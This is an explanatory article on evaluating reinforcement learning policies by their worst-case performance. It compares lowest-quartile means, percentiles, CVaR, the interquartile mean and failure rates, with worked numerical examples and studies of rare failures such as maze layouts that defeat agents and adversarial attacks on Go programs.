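# Evaluating the worst-case performance of learned policies: lowest-quartile returns versus average returns

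## Returns, test episodes and the lowest quartile

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation. Researchers mostly judge a policy by its average score over a set of test runs. Worst-case evaluation focuses on the lowest of those scores. One way to measure this is to use the worst quarter of the runs, called the lowest quartile.

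### From reward to return

For example, a simulated two-legged robot might have to walk along a 100-metre track. Many times a second, the policy receives an observation (the angles and speeds of the joints) and chooses an action (a torque for each motor). After each action, the simulator computes the robot's new position and a reward, which is a single number. In this example, the reward is one point for every metre of progress.

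An episode is one attempt from start to end. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) introduced a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning environments, in which each episode begins from a randomly drawn starting state and runs until the environment reaches a terminal state. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes the interface's successor, which distinguishes termination, when an episode ends because of the environment's state (for example, the robot has fallen), from truncation, when it ends because the time limit has run out.

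The return is the total reward over one episode. A robot that falls after five metres has a return of 5, and one that reaches the end of the track has a return of 100. A robot has the same return of 60 whether it falls at sixty metres or walks so slowly that time runs out there.

Many papers also use a discounted return. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces it for tasks that never end, where a plain sum could be infinite. Discounting multiplies each reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. A fall late in a long episode therefore barely lowers the discounted return, so the plain total is safer to record for finding bad episodes.

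A test episode is an episode run only to measure a policy that no longer changes. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), the first benchmark results on that collection of Atari games came from agents that trained for a fixed period and then played a number of evaluation episodes without learning, and the reported figure was the average score. Using the average also has a basis in theory. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, treats choosing a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards as a case of the principle of maximum expected utility.

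The robot will usually get a different return if it runs the same policy again. A policy therefore has a distribution of returns, and *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) treats the spread of that distribution as a property to measure in its own right. The function F(x), the share of episodes whose return is x or less, describes the distribution. The mean and the quartile each summarize F in one number.

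### Where the variation comes from

Some of the spread in returns comes from chance within an episode. The robot starts each attempt in a slightly different posture, and the simulator may add random pushes or sensor noise. The policy may also sample its actions at random. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) defines a policy as a probability distribution over actions given the current state. Chance can't be eliminated on real hardware, so *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of a learned controller that swings up and balances a pole on a cart, warns against picking the best policy from a single evaluation run. It also reports that early and late policies were not tested under quite the same conditions. As training went on, the computer took longer to update the policy between attempts, so the free-swinging pole lost more of its leftover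 energy during the wait and the next evaluation probably began from a harder position.

Levels also differ. A level is one configuration of the test environment, such as a particular maze or, for the robot, a particular stretch of terrain. Suppose there are four equally likely levels. Robot A always succeeds on three but succeeds only 20% of the time on the fourth, a staircase. Robot B succeeds 80% of the time on each level. Over many episodes on randomly chosen levels, both robots fail 20% of the time, so we cannot distinguish them from a pooled list of successes and failures. Both have a 20% success rate in their worst quarter of episodes, but in their worst quarter of levels, A succeeds 20% of the time and B succeeds 80%.

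So the meaning of "the worst quarter" depends on what is being divided into quarters. *No Regrets* (2024), a paper on choosing training levels automatically, uses levels as the unit. It finds the levels on which an agent does worst, runs the agent on them again, and reports the average success rate there.

Two training runs of the same method with the same settings can also produce very different policies. A training run is one complete training of a policy from its own random start. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports an example with DQN, an algorithm that trains a neural network to predict the return of each available action. When only chance varied between runs, on an environment that the paper calls relatively simple, DQN was more likely to fail than to learn a policy that solved it.

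This last kind of variation matters to anyone who claims that a *method* yields good policies, but not to someone who only wants to know how a single fixed policy behaves. Chan and colleagues measured the two separately. On simulated walking robots and similar tasks, they trained each algorithm 30 times, then tested the final policy of each run on 30 rollouts (stretches of test behaviour) of 1,000 steps. They applied the same tail formula once across the training runs and once across the rollouts of each fixed policy. The algorithm SAC beat another algorithm, TD3, on every reliability measure taken during training, but both did relatively poorly on the measures taken across rollouts.

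### What "seed" can mean

Papers often report results "over ten seeds". A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and an experiment has several generators. An environment seed fixes things like the terrain and the robot's starting posture. A training seed fixes the network's initial weights and the random choices made during learning. Chan and colleagues list the optimisation seed and the environment seed as separate factors, each of which an experimenter may fix or vary.

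"Seed" can mean a training run or a set of test conditions, and the meaning can change how much evidence a sentence describes. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses "seed" to mean a whole training run. The experimenters trained on ten reporting seeds, tested each policy for 100 episodes, averaged those 100 returns into one value, and computed their intervals from the ten values. A reader who took "ten seeds" to mean ten starting positions of one policy would mistake ten training runs for one. During testing, all the methods within one seed also met the same starting states and actuator faults, so the word covered both a training run and a set of test conditions. The terms "training run" and "environment seed" avoid this ambiguity.

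### Ten returns, worked by hand

Suppose the robot has finished ten test episodes with these returns, in ascending order:

5, 20, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100

They add up to 680, so the mean is 68.

The 25th percentile is the return that a quarter of episodes fall at or below. A quarter of ten episodes is two and a half, so no return fits this definition exactly. The documentation for NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, gives a more general definition, under which the 25th percentile is a number with at most 25% of the returns strictly below it and at least 25% at or below it. Only 60 qualifies, with 20% of the returns below it and 30% at or below it. Software often gives a different value because it treats the ten returns as a sample from a wider distribution and interpolates between neighbouring returns.

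Most of the rules first compute a position in the sorted list,

$$h = 0.25\,(n + 1 - a - b) + a,$$

where n is the number of returns and a and b are constants that differ from rule to rule. The default rule in NumPy sets both constants to 1, which gives h = 0.25 × 9 + 1 = 3.25. The answer then lies a quarter of the way from the third return to the fourth: 60 + 0.25 × 10 = 62.5. With both constants at 0 the position is 2.75, and the answer is 20 + 0.75 × 40 = 50. The nine standard rules give seven different answers on these ten returns:

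| Rule, by its name in NumPy | Position in the list | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| closest_observation | 2 | 20 |
| interpolated_inverted_cdf | 2.5 | 40 |
| weibull | 2.75 | 50 |
| median_unbiased | 2.92 | 56.7 |
| normal_unbiased | 2.94 | 57.5 |
| hazen, inverted_cdf, averaged_inverted_cdf | 3 | 60 |
| linear (the default) | 3.25 | 62.5 |

The most common answers are 50, 60 and 62.5. Excel gives 50 with PERCENTILE.EXC and 62.5 with PERCENTILE.INC. The answers differ this much because the list is short and has a large gap, between 20 and 60, where the lowest quarter ends. With hundreds of episodes, neighbouring returns usually lie close together, so the choice of rule matters much less. A percentile taken from ten or twenty episodes is hard to reproduce without knowing the rule.

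The lowest-quartile mean is the average return over the worst quarter of episodes. It is the 25% case of a statistic from finance, conditional value at risk or CVaR, which takes the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Chan and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le q_\alpha\right].$$

Here X is the return of a random episode, $q_\alpha$ is the α-quantile of X (the 25th percentile for α = 0.25), and the right-hand side is the average of X given that X is at or below $q_\alpha$. At α = 1 the statistic includes every episode and equals the ordinary mean, which is the risk-neutral case in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025). As α decreases, the average covers fewer and worse episodes.

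For a smooth distribution the formula is exact. On a list of ten it goes slightly wrong. With $q_\alpha$ = 60 the condition admits 5, 20 and 60, whose average is 28.3, but those three episodes are 30% of the data and not 25%. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall* (another name for the same statistic, with the sign reversed so that losses come out positive), identified this excess and subtracted it:

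$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[X\,\mathbf{1}_{X \le q_\alpha}\big] - q_\alpha\big(P[X \le q_\alpha] - \alpha\big)\Big).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}_{X \le q_\alpha}$ equals 1 when the return is at or below the quantile and 0 otherwise. On the ten returns the first term is (5 + 20 + 60)/10 = 8.5, and the correction is 60 × (0.30 − 0.25) = 3. The result is 5.5/0.25 = 22. By hand it is easier to count two and a half episodes, with the third at half weight:

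$$\frac{5 + 20 + 0.5 \times 60}{2.5} = 22.$$

A cruder practice is to round 2.5 down and average the worst two episodes, which gives 12.5. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that the rounded-down average converges to the fractional one as the sample grows, so rounding makes little difference in a large test. In a small test, it can make the statistic jump as α changes. On these ten returns, the rounded-down average stays at 12.5 for every α from 20% to just under 30%, then jumps to 28.3 at 30%, while the fractional form rises smoothly between the same two values.

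Ties can distort the lowest-quartile mean more than rounding does. Suppose ten episodes each score 1 for success or 0 for failure, and nine succeed. The 25th percentile is 1, and every episode scores at or below it, so the conditional formula averages all ten and returns 0.9. The fractional form gives (0 + 1 + 0.5)/2.5 = 0.6.

Experimenters can avoid a fractional number of tail episodes by choosing a total that makes the tail a whole number. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) computes a 10% CVaR in one set of experiments from the worst two of 20 episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) uses the worst ten of 100, but it measures cost, so these are the ten *highest* values and a lower CVaR is better. Some authors also label the same tail by the part they leave out, so a "90%" CVaR and a "10%" CVaR may be the same number. Comparing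 figures across papers therefore requires checking both whether the quantity is a return or a cost and how the tail is labelled.

### Two meanings of "lowest-quartile return"

Statisticians use "quartile" for both a cut point and the group of values on one side of it, so "lowest-quartile return" can mean either the 25th percentile (the best return within the worst quarter) or the lowest-quartile mean (the average return in that quarter). For the ten returns above, the 25th percentile is about 60 and the lowest-quartile mean is about 22. Published evaluations use both kinds of number. For example, *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a tenth percentile of ten-episode averages, while the studies with 20 and 100 episodes report a tail mean.

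The lowest-quartile mean and the 25th percentile can rank policies in opposite orders. A second robot might have the same seven best returns as the first, but 45, 50 and 55 in place of 5, 20 and 60. Its lowest-quartile mean is (45 + 50 + 27.5)/2.5 = 49, far above the first robot's 22. Its 25th percentile under the default rule is 58.75, slightly below the first robot's 62.5. Under the rule that gave 50 for the first robot, the second robot's percentile is 53.75, so the second robot ranks higher.

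All these figures come from ten particular episodes, and another ten would give different ones. A confidence interval is a range computed from the sample by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of cases, usually 95%, if the whole experiment were repeated many times. As *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) points out for its own bounds on robot performance, a bound computed from random rollouts is itself random, so the 95% describes how often the method works, not how sure one can be of a particular range.

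## How a high average return conceals rare failures

A policy can have a high average return and still fail badly. Sometimes the failures occur during testing, but the good episodes outweigh them in the average. A better statistic can reveal these failures. If the test has too few episodes or the levels are too alike, however, the failures may not occur at all, and then no statistic computed from the results can reveal them.

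### Failures outweighed by good episodes

Suppose policy A returns 100 in 99% of episodes and −1000 in the other 1%, while policy B returns 85 every time. A's mean is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1000 = 89, so a comparison of averages puts A ahead by four points. Other statistics give other answers:

| Statistic | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 89 | 85 | A |
| 25th percentile | 100 | 85 | A |
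| Lowest-quartile mean | 56 | 85 | B |
| Mean of the worst 1% | −1000 | 85 | B |

A's advantage is even larger at the 25th percentile than in the mean. Only 1% of A's returns lie below 100, so its 25th percentile is 100. It would still be 100 if the disaster lost A a million points, or if the disaster happened in 24% of episodes. In the second case, A's mean would fall to −164. The 25th percentile does not show failures that occur in fewer than one in four episodes, however severe they are.

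The lowest-quartile mean includes A's failures but averages them with good episodes. A's worst quarter consists of the 1% of episodes that fail, returning −1000, and another 24% that return 100, so its mean is (24 × 100 − 1000)/25 = 56. Because a failed episode returns 1100 less than a good one, the 1% failure rate lowers the lowest-quartile mean by 1100/25 = 44 points and the overall mean by 1100/100 = 11.

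More generally, the average over the worst fraction α of A's episodes is 100 − 11/α, for any α of at least 1%. This is below 85 whenever α is under about 73%, so almost any tail average would have ranked B above A here. The choice of α matters more when failures are rarer. If A failed once in a thousand episodes, its lowest-quartile mean would be 95.6, and A would rank above B again. The lowest-quartile mean ranks B first only if A fails more often than about once in 293 episodes.

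### What the interquartile mean discards

Many reinforcement learning papers now report the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of the scores. For the ten returns in the previous section, with 60 and 90 at half weight, the IQM is (30 + 70 + 75 + 80 + 85 + 45)/5 = 77, compared with a mean of 68 and a lowest-quartile mean of 22. Either of the two worst returns, 5 and 20, could fall to −1000 without changing the IQM. Policy A has an IQM of 100.

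Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended the interquartile mean for a different problem: comparing training methods across many tasks with few training runs. Researchers usually have 3 to 10 runs per task, because five runs on each of some 50 Atari games can take more than 1,000 GPU days. They rescale the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is the level of an average human. One game can then dominate the mean. For example, two of the algorithms compared in the paper scored above 50 on the game James Bond. The median avoids this, but an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median, and the median also varies a lot between small sets of runs.

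Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to measure how much the median and interquartile mean (IQM) scores varied between sets. The median remained substantially uncertain even with 50 runs, while the IQM had much smaller confidence intervals. The researchers also compared one algorithm with a copy whose scores they had artificially raised. With the median, they needed 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement, far more than with the IQM.

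These are good reasons to use the IQM to measure a method's typical performance. But the outliers that distort the mean on Atari are mostly very high scores, and the IQM drops the lowest quarter of scores as well as the highest. A paper that reports only an IQM therefore gives no evidence about its worst quarter of scores.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommended two tools that keep the lower tail. A performance profile plots, for each threshold τ, the share of scores above τ:

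$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau].$$

Here M is the number of tasks, N is the number of training runs per task, and $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run n on task m. The share of scores at or below τ is one minus the curve's height at τ, so the failures appear at the left end of the curve.

The same plot works for single episodes. A's curve drops from 1 to 0.99 at a return of −1000, stays there until 100, and then falls to zero. B's curve stays at 1 until 85 and then falls to zero. Between −1000 and 85, A's curve is one percentage point below B's, which is easy to miss on a plot. Between 85 and 100, it is 99 points above. The area under a profile corresponds to the mean (Agarwal and Castro, 2021, *RLiable*). Relative to B, A loses an area of 1085 × 0.01 = 10.85 over the first range and gains 15 × 0.99 = 14.85 over the second, which gives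 A its four-point lead in average return.

The second tool is the optimality gap, the average shortfall below a target γ:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\gamma - X,\,0)\big],$$

where X is a score. A score above the target counts as no shortfall, so a very good result on one task can't make up for a bad one on another. On Atari, Agarwal and colleagues set γ to 1, the human level.

The gap's usefulness for finding failures depends on the target, γ. With γ = 85, A's gap is 10.85 and B's is zero, so B ranks higher. With γ = 100, A's gap is 11 and B's is 15, so A ranks higher. No return exceeds 100 in this example, so the gap at γ = 100 is 100 minus the mean and adds no information. Agarwal and Castro note the same identity on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks where researchers divide each score by the maximum. To find failures, researchers should set γ to the lowest acceptable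 score, not a perfect one.

On Atari, the algorithm IQN seemed better than Rainbow at thresholds of 2 and above but worse at lower thresholds. The optimality gap also ranked the algorithms differently from the IQM and the median. Agarwal and colleagues took this to mean that recent algorithms had improved on average relative to humans but seemed to do worse on the games where they were still below human level.

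Even so, the lower tail of a published profile may contain no information about single episodes. In the study with 26 games, each score was the average return of one training run over 100 test episodes. The low scores therefore came from bad training runs and hard games. If policy A had one disastrous episode in its 100, the profile would include only its average return of 89, which is high enough to hide the failure.

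### Failures that never occur in the test

*Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, 2019) was an early demonstration that a test can miss failures entirely. The researchers studied agents that had to find a goal in computer-generated 3D mazes, seen from a first-person view. Agents had recently reached human-level average performance on these mazes. The researchers searched over maze structures for layouts on which the agents did badly, and found mazes where the agents failed to reach the goal, including some that were surprisingly simple.

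*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), an overview of DeepMind's testing research, gives more detail on this result. Randomly drawn mazes almost never had a high probability of failure, so a larger random test would have helped little. The mazes found by the search still had a high failure probability after the researchers removed many of the walls, so the agents probably did not fail because the layouts were too complicated. Ruderman and colleagues found that the failures also carried over to other agents, some with very different architectures, so they were not specific to one trained network.

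The search showed that such mazes exist but did not measure how often an agent will meet one. If the agent only faces mazes from the same generator, such mazes hardly affect its expected return, and the high average is an accurate summary. The average becomes misleading when the mazes come from another source, such as a human designer who prefers simple layouts.

A failure can also be too rare to appear in a test, even when the test draws on the same situations as the real task. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Five such agents ranged from one fall in 60,000 episodes to one in 180,000. A test of a thousand episodes would almost always contain no falls, so the researchers developed a learned predictor to choose the most dangerous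 starting positions. Policy A fails far more often than the humanoid, but more than a third of 100-episode tests would still contain none of its failures, and A would then score 100 on every statistic in the table.

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents in gridworlds, which are simple environments made of squares, and varied the number of training environments. Even when standard agents performed almost optimally in 1,000 training environments, they did not reliably avoid catastrophes in new ones. The researchers reduced catastrophes significantly by using several networks to represent uncertainty and by adding a classifier trained to recognise dangerous actions, but neither change eliminated them. High training scores are therefore weak evidence of safety in new environments.

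Training for a high average return can produce a policy that fails in rare situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* (2025) gives the example of a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. A policy that always goes to the corner gets almost the same average return as one that looks for the cheese. If the cheese were elsewhere in one maze out of a thousand, always going to the corner would lower the average return by at most 0.1%, so training for the average would do little to correct the policy. The paper proposes training on the situations with the highest expected regret, which is the difference between the policy's return and that of an optimal policy. A policy that always goes to the corner has high regret in the mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so training concentrates on those mazes.

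An opponent can also look for failures on purpose. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes programs trained to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. The attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo even when it used enough search to play at a superhuman level. They won by luring it into serious blunders, although they were not good at Go in the ordinary sense. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs, human experts could learn to use it, and the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist it. KataGo's record was accurate for ordinary games, but the frequency of a failure in those games is a poor guide to how often it will happen when an opponent can choose the position.

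In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott and colleagues (2021) proposed adding something like software unit tests to the evaluation of agents that must work alongside people. Designers look for edge cases in how a human partner might behave and in the states the agent might encounter, then write a test for each. This way they can test known dangers that rarely appear in random episodes. But they can only write tests for dangers they have thought of, and few people would have thought to test an easy maze.

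### When expected return is the right criterion

There is still a good argument for judging policies by their average return if the reward values every outcome correctly, because the average then already accounts for disasters. Over a thousand episodes, an operator can expect policy A to produce 990 good episodes and ten disasters, for a total of 89,000 points, and policy B to earn 85,000. A's total already includes a penalty of 1000 points for each disaster, so an operator who rejects A because of the disasters counts them twice. An operator who thinks the disasters are worse than that should raise the penalty and compute the average again.

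*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) takes the standard formal view that the return represents the designer's preferences between probability distributions over possible histories. The designer prefers whichever distribution has the higher expected return. The paper defines even catastrophe in terms of expected return, on a scale that runs from the value attained if nobody deploys the agent down to the usually much lower value of a history that has nothing to do with human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than no robot, so it is harmful but far from catastrophic.

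Tail statistics can also lead to a poor choice of policy when the reward is correct. A policy that always returns 86 has a higher lowest-quartile mean than one that returns 85 in a quarter of episodes and 1000 in the rest. Choosing the first policy would give up 914 points in most episodes to gain one point in the others.

A large enough penalty for accidents can make even the plain average a very strict safety criterion. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. Suppose each faultless mile earns one point and each at-fault accident loses 100 million. Any car with more than a one in 100 million chance of such an accident per mile then has a negative expected return, and the company should not deploy it.

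The argument works only if the reward gives a disaster the right value. A's lead over B disappears if a disaster's true value is −1400 instead of −1000, and at −1500 A's mean is 84, one point below B's. Anyone who isn't sure of the value to within 40% can't rank these two policies by their means. Many rewards include no penalty for failure. The walking robot in the previous section earns one point per metre, so a fall loses it only the points for the metres it didn't walk, and the reward deducts nothing for a broken motor or an injured bystander. Marklund and colleagues assume that designers could state their preferences in full given enough time, and call the doubt that remains until then "specification uncertainty". Reporting the failure rate alongside the mean lets readers apply their own penalty for failure.

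The test must also include enough episodes for the failure to occur. The argument concerns the expected return, but a test only provides a sample average. Suppose the company's car has an accident once in ten million miles, which is ten times too often. Its expected return is 1 − 10 = −9 points per mile. In a test of a million miles, the company will most likely see no accident and measure an average of +1. If it sees one accident, it will measure about −99, so neither result is close to −9. As Uesato and colleagues point out, the company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the accident rate is low enough.

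The more return a policy loses in a rare failure, the more its average depends on whether the test happened to include one. Suppose policy A returns 100 in a normal episode and −1,000 in a failure, while policy B always averages 85. In a test of 100 episodes, A averages 100 with no failures, 89 with one and 78 with two, so it scores higher than B unless it fails at least twice.

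## Choosing the tail and the statistic

A tail figure depends on what the evaluator sorts from worst to best and which number summarises the bottom of the sorted list. Published papers differ on both choices, and either one can reverse a ranking.

### Episodes, levels or training runs

Suppose a policy succeeds half the time on every level. Half of its episodes fail, so the success rate is 0 on its worst quarter of episodes but 0.5 on its worst quarter of levels. The worst episodes matter more to someone who uses the policy on a new level each time, while the worst levels matter more when each user is stuck with one. A cleaning robot that can't clean a particular flat will fail its owner every day, however well it does in other flats.

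Differences between training runs matter to a team that will train once and deploy whatever policy comes out. Suppose method M always produces a policy that returns 0 in a quarter of its episodes and 100 in the rest. With method N, a quarter of the training runs produce a policy that always returns 0, and the others produce one that always returns 100. Both methods have a mean return of 75.

| Calculation | Method M | Method N |
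|---|---|---|
| Worst quarter of episodes in each run, then the average over runs | 0 | 75 |
| Average return of each run, then the worst quarter of runs | 75 | 0 |
| Worst quarter of all episodes from all runs together | 0 | 0 |

Researchers use both of the first two orders. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* computed its 10% CVaR at each of the last ten training iterations, then averaged the results over those iterations and five training runs. Method N would score better under this calculation, and the score would not show that a quarter of its runs are useless.

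*Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* averages returns before taking a low percentile. It compares methods that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour, without trying out actions themselves, on sixteen datasets from a simulated industrial plant. During training, the researchers regularly ran the current policy for ten rollouts and recorded the average return. They pooled the last 10% of these averages from five training runs and reported the tenth percentile, which they describe as closer to a worst-case analysis than the usual mean.

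The tenth percentile of the pooled values suits the researchers' purpose. An offline practitioner has no reliable way to pick the best moment to stop training, so they wanted to know how bad the policy might be at an arbitrary late moment. This statistic can also detect a single bad training run. On data from a mediocre controller, the WSBC algorithm scored −68.9 with 40% random actions and −62.9 with 80%, but −243 with 60%. One bad run out of five could cause this, because it would supply 20% of the pooled values and the tenth percentile would fall among them.

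A low percentile of returns averaged over several episodes doesn't show how bad a single episode can be. Suppose each episode of a policy independently returns 100 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise. The tenth percentile of single-episode returns is 0. The average of ten episodes is 60 or less with probability 12%, and 50 or less with probability 3%, so the tenth percentile of the averages is 60. A reader who took 60 for the return of a near-worst episode would be badly wrong, because on average one episode in five returns 0.

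With levels, an evaluator can plot the whole tail. *No Regrets* plots the average success rate on the worst fraction α of levels, for every α, in a simulated navigation task called JaxNav. At α = 100% (all levels), the training methods performed similarly. Over a wide range of smaller α, the paper's own method did better, which a comparison of averages would have missed. However, some computer-generated levels have no solution. One comparison method, which chose training levels by how often the agent failed, did well when it could draw only solvable levels and poorly otherwise, because it concentrated on the impossible ones. Impossible levels also affect testing, because if they make up a quarter of the test levels, every policy scores 0 on its worst quarter.

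### Seven measures of reliability

Chan and colleagues measure several tails side by side and distinguish dispersion, the width of a distribution, from risk, the depth of its lower tail. They measure dispersion with the interquartile range, the 75th percentile minus the 25th. This range leaves out both tails, so they use CVaR to measure risk.

| Source of variation | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
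| Time, within one training run | Interquartile range in a sliding window, after removing the trend | Short-term: CVaR of the changes between successive evaluations. Long-term: CVaR of the drawdown |
| Training runs | Interquartile range across runs, after smoothing | CVaR of the runs' final performance |
| Rollouts of a fixed policy | Interquartile range across rollouts | CVaR across rollouts |

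Drawdown is the drop from the highest score so far. If successive evaluations during training give 50, 80, 70, 60 and 90, the largest single drop is 10 but the largest drawdown is 20, because two small drops came in a row.

The researchers applied these measures to five algorithms (REINFORCE, DDPG, PPO, TD3 and SAC) on simulated bodies from OpenAI Gym. They mention seven environments but list six: Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid, Reacher, Swimmer and Walker2d. Each of the 30 training runs lasted two million steps. They also analysed existing data on four algorithms from the DQN family (DQN, C51, IQN and a version of Rainbow) on 60 Atari games, with five training runs per game. For each measure, they ranked the algorithms within each task and averaged the ranks over tasks.

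The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. On the simulated bodies, SAC and TD3 had the best medians and REINFORCE had the worst, but SAC and TD3 had poor reliability across rollouts. On Atari, Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures, in some cases significantly. Rankings also varied somewhat between environments. SAC's training runs were at least as consistent as other algorithms' runs on most of the bodies, but slightly less consistent on HalfCheetah.

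These rankings don't show which algorithm had the lowest returns in its worst episodes. Chan and colleagues divide each measure by the algorithm's own performance, because variability tends to grow with the scores. For finished policies, they divide by the median. Suppose one policy has a median of 100 and a CVaR of 50, and another has a median of 40 and a CVaR of 30. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.75, so the second policy counts as more reliable although its bad episodes return 20 points less. This matters most for SAC and TD3, which have the highest medians. Someone choosing a policy to deploy should compare the undivided CVaRs.

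### What each statistic shows

*Beyond Expected Return* opens with a robot that cooks breakfast. One policy makes the best breakfast ever 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, about one day a week. Another makes a slightly worse breakfast every day. The two policies have the same expected return, but most people would probably prefer the second.

On a scale where burned eggs are worth 0 and the best breakfast is worth 100, the steady robot returns 85 every day. A third, uneven robot returns 70 on half of the days and 100 on the other half. The median absolute deviation, in the last row of the table, is the median distance of the returns from their median.

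| Statistic | Steady | Egg-burning | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| 25th percentile | 85 | 100 | 70 |
| Lowest-quartile mean | 85 | 40 | 70 |
| Lowest possible return | 85 | 0 | 70 |
| Failure rate (returns below 50) | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 85 | 49 | 70 |
| Mean minus median absolute deviation | 85 | 85 | 70 |

The egg-burning robot ranks first by the 25th percentile, just as policy A did in the previous section. A percentile suits a promise such as "three days out of four will be at least this good". It is also useful when the lowest values are meaningless, for example when the simulator occasionally crashes and records a return of minus a million.

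CVaR accounts for severity, but because it is an average, it can't distinguish a few disasters from many mediocre days. The egg-burning robot's worst quarter consists of 15% burned eggs and 10% excellent breakfasts, which average 40. A robot whose worst quarter consisted entirely of breakfasts worth 40 would have the same CVaR. CVaR also requires a reward scale on which averages make sense. With such a scale, it is usually the best single number for comparing policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, recommends worst-case and tail metrics for safety-critical tasks and gives the formula for CVaR, applied to a quantity to be minimized, such as latency.

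When episodes are scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, CVaR gives no information beyond the failure rate. If a share p of episodes fail, the average over the worst fraction α is 1 − p/α, or 0 when p is larger than α. A policy that fails in at least a quarter of its episodes therefore has a lowest-quartile mean of 0, whether it fails 30% or 90% of the time.

The minimum return in a test is the hardest statistic to compare because it tends to fall as more episodes are run. If returns are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the lowest of ten episodes averages about 9 and the lowest of a hundred about 1. Two minima are therefore comparable only if they come from equal numbers of episodes, and even then each depends on a single episode. The minimum is useful for choosing which recording to watch, but it is a true worst case only when the evaluator can run every possible condition, such as a short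 list of levels in a deterministic simulator.

A true worst case can also be too strict a standard. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) argue in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. They accept worst-case assessment for some low-level control tasks, such as following a planned trajectory, but not as a general rule.

The failure rate is the easiest figure to explain, and the right one for events that either happen or don't, such as collisions. But it doesn't measure how severe the failures are. Two cars that each crash once in a thousand trips have the same failure rate even if one crashes at walking pace and the other on a motorway. Majumdar and Pavone make the same objection to limits on the probability that a cost exceeds a threshold, which stay satisfied however much worse the costs above the threshold become. Reporting the average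 return of the failed episodes alongside the failure rate supplies most of the missing information.

### Why CVaR is coherent and a percentile is not

In finance, the usual argument for CVaR over a percentile is that CVaR is coherent. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a review of tail measures in robotics, lists the four properties that make up coherence. Majumdar and Pavone explain them with an imaginary agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs:

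- Monotonicity: if one robot never costs less than another, its deposit is at least as large.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of 10 raises the deposit by 10.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

A percentile can violate the last of these. Suppose two robots each break down independently on 20% of days, at a cost of 100. If the agency sets the deposit at the smallest amount that the daily cost exceeds on at most a quarter of days, the deposit for each robot is 0. But at least one of the two breaks down on 1 − 0.8² = 36% of days, so the deposit for the pair is 100, which is more than the sum of the separate deposits.

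With CVaR at 25%, each robot needs a deposit of (0.20 × 100)/0.25 = 80. For the pair, the worst quarter of days consists of the 4% on which both break down and another 21% on which one does, so the deposit is (0.04 × 200 + 0.21 × 100)/0.25 = 116. This is less than the 160 needed for the two robots separately, as subadditivity requires.

The result depends on how the formula handles ties. Acerbi and Tasche point out that the plain conditional average, which Chan and colleagues use, can lose subadditivity when the distribution has jumps, and it does so in this example. A single robot's loss is 0 or more every day, so the conditional average includes all days and gives 20 per robot. For the pair it gives (0.04 × 200 + 0.32 × 100)/0.36 = 111, far more than the 40 from adding the two robots' separate averages. The fractional form counts only part of a tied group, and *Expected Shortfall as a Tool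 for Financial Risk Management* proves that it is subadditive for any distribution.

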